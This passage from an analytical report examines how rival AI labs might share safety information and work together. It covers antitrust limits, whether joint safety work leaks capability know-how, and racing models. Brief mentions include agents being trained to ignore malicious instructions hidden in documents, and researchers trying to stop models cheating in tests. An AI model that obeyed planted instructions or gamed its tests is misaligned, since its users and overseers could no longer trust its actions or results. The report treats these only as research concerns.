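| Anthropic's exception for safety tests | Model answers | From Anthropic to outside testers, possibly including OpenAI | Anthropic's API |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Among members | The Forum |
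| Distillation data | Signs that someone is copying a model | Among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Reportedly the Forum |
| SAFA (planned) | Incident reports and common standards | Reports from labs to SAFA, standards from SAFA to labs | SAFA, outside testers and auditors |
| White House accord | Safety standards and good practice | Among the six companies | Regular meetings |
| Paris call | Early warnings, and models' capabilities and risks | From each developer, to recipients not yet clear | Not yet clear |
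| Embedded evaluators (pledged) | Internal information about models | From each lab to its evaluators, not to rivals | The evaluators' organisation |

Antitrust law affects which of these exchanges the labs can safely expand. The Federal Trade Commission imposed restrictions at NUMMI to prevent price-fixing, and by the same reasoning AI labs should find it easier to defend sharing a list of attacks than sharing prices or launch dates. Distillation data may fall in between, because it can reveal a lab's customers and how much they use its models.

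Agreeing to slow down would be riskier still. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. A company can make that decision alone, but if two labs agreed on the same delay, a court might treat the agreement as a conspiracy between competitors to hold back a product. The labs would probably want the government's permission before comparing schedules.

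## Would joint safety work leak capability know-how unevenly?

Rival AI labs might refuse to do safety research together for fear that one would learn more than it taught. They might reason that joint work would expose some of each lab's capability know-how, meaning its knowledge of how to make AI systems more powerful, and that some labs could absorb more of what they saw than others. The better absorber would then gain at its partner's expense, because the labs compete for many of the same customers.

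How convincing this is depends on the kind of safety work. Two labs reveal a great deal about how they train their models when they train a safer model together, but hardly anything when they agree on how to report accidents.

### What would safety work expose?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates four areas of safety work by the risks of sharing them. The paper is about rival states, mainly the United States and China, so applying its ratings to rival companies is an inference.

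| Area | Advances AI capabilities generally | Helps the rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
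| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. The partners can agree in advance what an inspector may check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still notice its hardware and security systems. Protocols are safer to share because they mostly consist of what everyone in the field already knows.

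Evaluations are riskier because testers need ways to draw out a model's full abilities to find out how much harm it could do. For example, researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers now build this instruction into their products. A lab that teaches a rival such a technique to improve a safety test may also improve the rival's product. Shared infrastructure, such as a computing centre, carries a similar risk because the partners can use it for almost any research, though sharing it also makes each partner more likely to notice what the other is doing with it.

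These ratings come from reasoning about each area, not from measurements of what partners learned. They also leave out research on training models to behave better, which is probably where a lab would reveal the most about its methods.

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, should pass on to institutes in other countries. She sorts the options into three tiers.

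| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early safety research, detailed testing methods, forecasts of what models will be able to do |
| Do not share by default | Access to unreleased models, their test results, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, training secrets |

Timing matters as well as content. Thurnherr would withhold an unreleased model's test results but consider sharing them after its release, when competitors can study the model themselves. Before release, leaked results could show a competitor which lines of research are promising, even without explaining how to pursue them. The companies might also stop cooperating with an institute that shared too much, if the law allowed them to.

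The two papers broadly agree that standards are safer to share than detailed tests, but the two groups are not independent, since Thurnherr is also one of Bucknall's co-authors.

### Can labs share safety without sharing capability?

Rivals have sometimes shared a safety technology without giving away the dangerous technology it controls. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

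AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from the systems they make safe. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. RLHF can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at following ordinary instructions. This is a capability externality, a gain in capability that arises as a side effect of safety research. If one lab showed another how it chooses the people who compare answers and writes their instructions, the second lab could use what it learned to improve both safety and capability.

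An externality can affect both labs equally. If two labs developed a better version of RLHF together and both used it equally well, neither would fall behind, but AI as a whole would become more powerful sooner. That may worry people who want more time for safety research. Bucknall and colleagues note that this can be a reason for a lab not to do a project at all, even alone.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of skills such as reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score, then measured how well it matched the models' ranking on safety tests. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which rates a model's answers in a conversation, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5%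 on average, so these two supposed tests of alignment were about as close to capability as capability tests were to each other.

This correlation shows that more capable models score higher on some safety tests. It doesn't show that safety work makes models more capable, which is what a capability externality requires. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are also poor measures of whether a model is dangerous, because people naturally prefer more competent answers. The more useful finding for labs is that researchers could not easily predict which safety tests would be uncorrelated with capability. A project that two labs choose because it sounds as if it concerns only safety may therefore involve capability too.

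More recent evidence suggests that capability and safety can be separated. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews research on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, and concludes that gains in capability and safety are only partly correlated. An agent may become much better at using a tool correctly without getting better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a document. Extra safety training reduced such weaknesses substantially more than general capability gains would predict.

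Even if safety results can be separated from capabilities, the know-how behind them may not be. An engineer who explains how to train an agent to ignore hidden instructions may also explain how her lab generates training examples, checks them and avoids damaging the agent's other skills. A rival could use all of this to train an agent for sales or programming. Labs can avoid most of this exposure by sharing the finished examples but not the method that produced them.

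*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) provides a checklist that labs could use before agreeing to a project. Its questions include whether the work would improve reasoning, planning or efficiency, and whether its safety gains depend on gains in capability. A "yes" counts as some evidence against the project but is not decisive. For a joint project, the labs would also need to ask what their engineers will have to explain to each other, which can matter more than what the project produces.

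### Which lab would learn more?

Research on alliances suggests that the AI labs most able to learn from each other are those that already know similar things, though this is an inference because the research comes from industries such as drugs, cars and electronics. Lane and Lubatkin's reasoning about relative absorptive capacity implies that two leading labs share the basic knowledge needed to understand each other's specialised methods. A researcher who has already tried five ways to stop a model from cheating in tests may understand from one remark why a sixth worked, while a researcher at a less experienced firm might not recognise the remark's value.

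The same similarity should make learning between leading labs fairly even. A firm that is far behind has more to learn but may lack the experienced staff or computing power to use what it learns. Suppose a leading lab works with either a close rival or a laggard. The leader and the close rival each know 3 useful methods that the other lacks. The laggard lacks 10 of the leader's methods and knows only 1 that the leader lacks.

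To benefit from a method, a lab has to recognise its value, assimilate it and apply it. Suppose the leader and the close rival each have a 90% chance at every step, or about 73% overall. The laggard's chances are 80%, 70% and only 20% at the last step, because it has too few chips to apply most of what it learns. That gives it about an 11% chance overall. If the partners saw all of each other's methods, they could expect to gain the following.

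| Leader's partner | Methods the partner gains | Methods the leader gains |
|---|---|---|
| Close rival | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Laggard with few chips | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Laggard with plenty of chips | 5.0 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the laggard's chance of applying a method rises from 20% to 90%. On these figures, the leader and its close rival gain equally. The leader has most to fear from a firm that is behind in knowledge but rich in computing power. Money alone may not be enough for such a firm to catch up, though, as GM's slow progress after NUMMI shows.

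Private benefits also differ between the labs. Google can use a better model in its search engine, phones and office software, whereas Anthropic has fewer products that could use one. In Khanna and colleagues' framework, Google would therefore have more reason to race. However, a joint safety project covers no market, so relative scope (the share of a firm's markets that the alliance covers) is close to zero for every lab. Any lab that picked up capability know-how would use it outside the project, starting with its main model. Private benefits would therefore tempt every lab, though they would tempt a firm with many products more.

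Many of these private benefits would also hurt the partner. An AI lab that learns how to make its model better at programming will probably sell that model to its partner's customers. In the earlier example of a carmaker that learns about batteries, by contrast, the partner may not mind if the batteries end up in forklift trucks.

### How much would a leak add?

A leak may do limited damage if the know-how was going to spread anyway. Researchers take their skills with them when they change jobs, labs publish papers, and competitors can study released models. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers coauthor more papers than researchers from any other pair of countries, including on AI safety. If a rival would have discovered a method within six months, a leak through joint safety work means the rival gets it at most six months sooner.

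Even if a rival would have picked up the same know-how six months later, leaking it early could be a serious loss, because six months is a long time in AI. Joint work may also expose things that papers and job changes don't. A lab can choose what to publish, but it has less control over what an engineer says when a partner asks why an experiment failed. An employee who leaves can describe only her own part of the work, while a joint project might bring a rival into contact with several teams. The free movement of know-how is therefore a good reason to doubt that every leak does serious harm, but a weaker one when a project would expose recent, unpublished methods.

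Tests of finished models are much less worrying. In the 2025 cross-tests, OpenAI and Anthropic got little more than answers from each other's public models. A rival can learn from these answers through distillation, but it could collect many of them as an ordinary customer. The added risk comes from relaxed filters, early access to unreleased models, and discussions between the testers.

Bucknall and colleagues report no case in which joint safety work leaked capability know-how, and Thurnherr's tiers are also based on reasoning about what could leak rather than known cases. This lack of reported cases is weak evidence that leaks are rare, because neither set out to count them and a leak would be hard to prove while both labs keep their training details secret. An auditor with access to both labs could gather better evidence by recording what each lab disclosed during the project and later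 checking whether the other had used it.

### Is the safety worth the leak?

A lab might accept some leakage because it would benefit from safer AI too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm develops AI beyond what safety knowledge can handle, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both therefore benefit from avoiding the disaster, even if they compete for everything else.

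Suppose a disaster would cost a lab $400 billion in future profits, and the know-how leaked through a joint safety project would cost it $2 billion. Ignoring any other costs, the project is worthwhile for the lab if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point. Nobody can say whether a typical project would do this because, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), no one has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger.

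Safety progress also has an indirect benefit in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Faster progress widens the range of conditions in which the firms can sustain slower development without a regulator. But even very fast safety progress does not rule out both firms racing. When risk is low and the firms start level, they cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown.

But the common benefit may not keep a lab in a joint project. In an alliance with a shared product, a firm that leaves early loses its share of the profits. A lab that left a safety project could take what it had learned, stop contributing and still keep much of the protection if its former partner continued the research and published the results. A large common benefit is therefore a better reason for labs to fund safety research than to trust each other to stay.

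A leader might pass on know-how deliberately. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether the bargain holds depends on the gap between the two countries. Under a similar bargain, a leading AI lab would accept some uneven learning in exchange for a rival's restraint, but it would want to be sure that the know-how it shared did not help the rival build the technology the rival had promised not to pursue.

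A leak that hurts the leader can also either raise or lower the overall risk, depending on how strong and hostile the laggard is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak or moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so a leak that helped it catch up could add to the danger. But when a strong laggard is hostile enough to cut corners while it is still behind, catching up can lower the risk that both face.

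### What if the labs learn only who is ahead?

A lab can learn that a rival is ahead without learning how the rival got there, for example from test results on unreleased models or a warning that a new model has a dangerous skill. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how such knowledge could make a race more dangerous even if no capability know-how leaks.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1:

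*Score = capability − safety*

The team with the highest score wins, so cutting corners on safety improves a team's chances. A team's safety level is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. Each team also has a level of enmity towards its rivals, from 0, where it doesn't mind which team succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which teams know different amounts about each other. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

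| Enmity | µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

AI labs test their own models, so they can't be as ignorant of capability as they would need to be for the race to be safest. Their choice is closer to the one between the last two columns. Sharing information about capability raises the risk in the first two rows but lowers it in the third, where the rivals are less hostile and skill matters less relative to cutting corners.

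When both teams know who is ahead, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. With enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A leader that is at least 1 ahead can choose full safety without being overtaken. Discovering that a rival is close therefore raises the risk of disaster, while discovering that it is far behind lowers it. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk, whatever their rival's position.

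The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models rival states and also allows for luck. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless a small lead almost settles the race. The 2013 warning is therefore strongest for races in which a slight lead wins nearly everything. It may not fit the current AI industry well, since several labs can sell successful models at the same time.

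In both models, the rivals choose their level of safety only once. But AI labs can respond to each other over months or years, which gives secrecy a further drawback. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

But more openness does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that can stop developing a dangerous technology but cannot restart. If each would be slow to learn that its rival had stopped, both may race until disaster. Faster detection can solve this, but at intermediate levels of trust it can make matters worse before it helps, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, whereas with slower news it might have stopped at once.

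*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence on how people react to their position in a race. The experiment paired 338 participants, who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff but added to the player's risk of a setback after winning or drawing. Participants who fell behind tended to make more unsafe choices, and those whose opponent had just chosen the unsafe option were more likely to choose it themselves.

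The result for opponents' choices is the more reliable of the two. The effect of race position was only just statistically significant in one of the main estimates and not significant in another. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the data failed to support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. The participants were also playing a short game, while a lab's managers have colleagues, regulators and a reputation to consider.

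If the effect of an opponent's choices carries over to labs, labs would benefit more from evidence that a rival is being careful than from a ranking of their models' capabilities. A shared evaluator could confirm that each lab had completed an agreed safety test or stopped at an agreed limit, without revealing to either lab how capable the other's unreleased model was.
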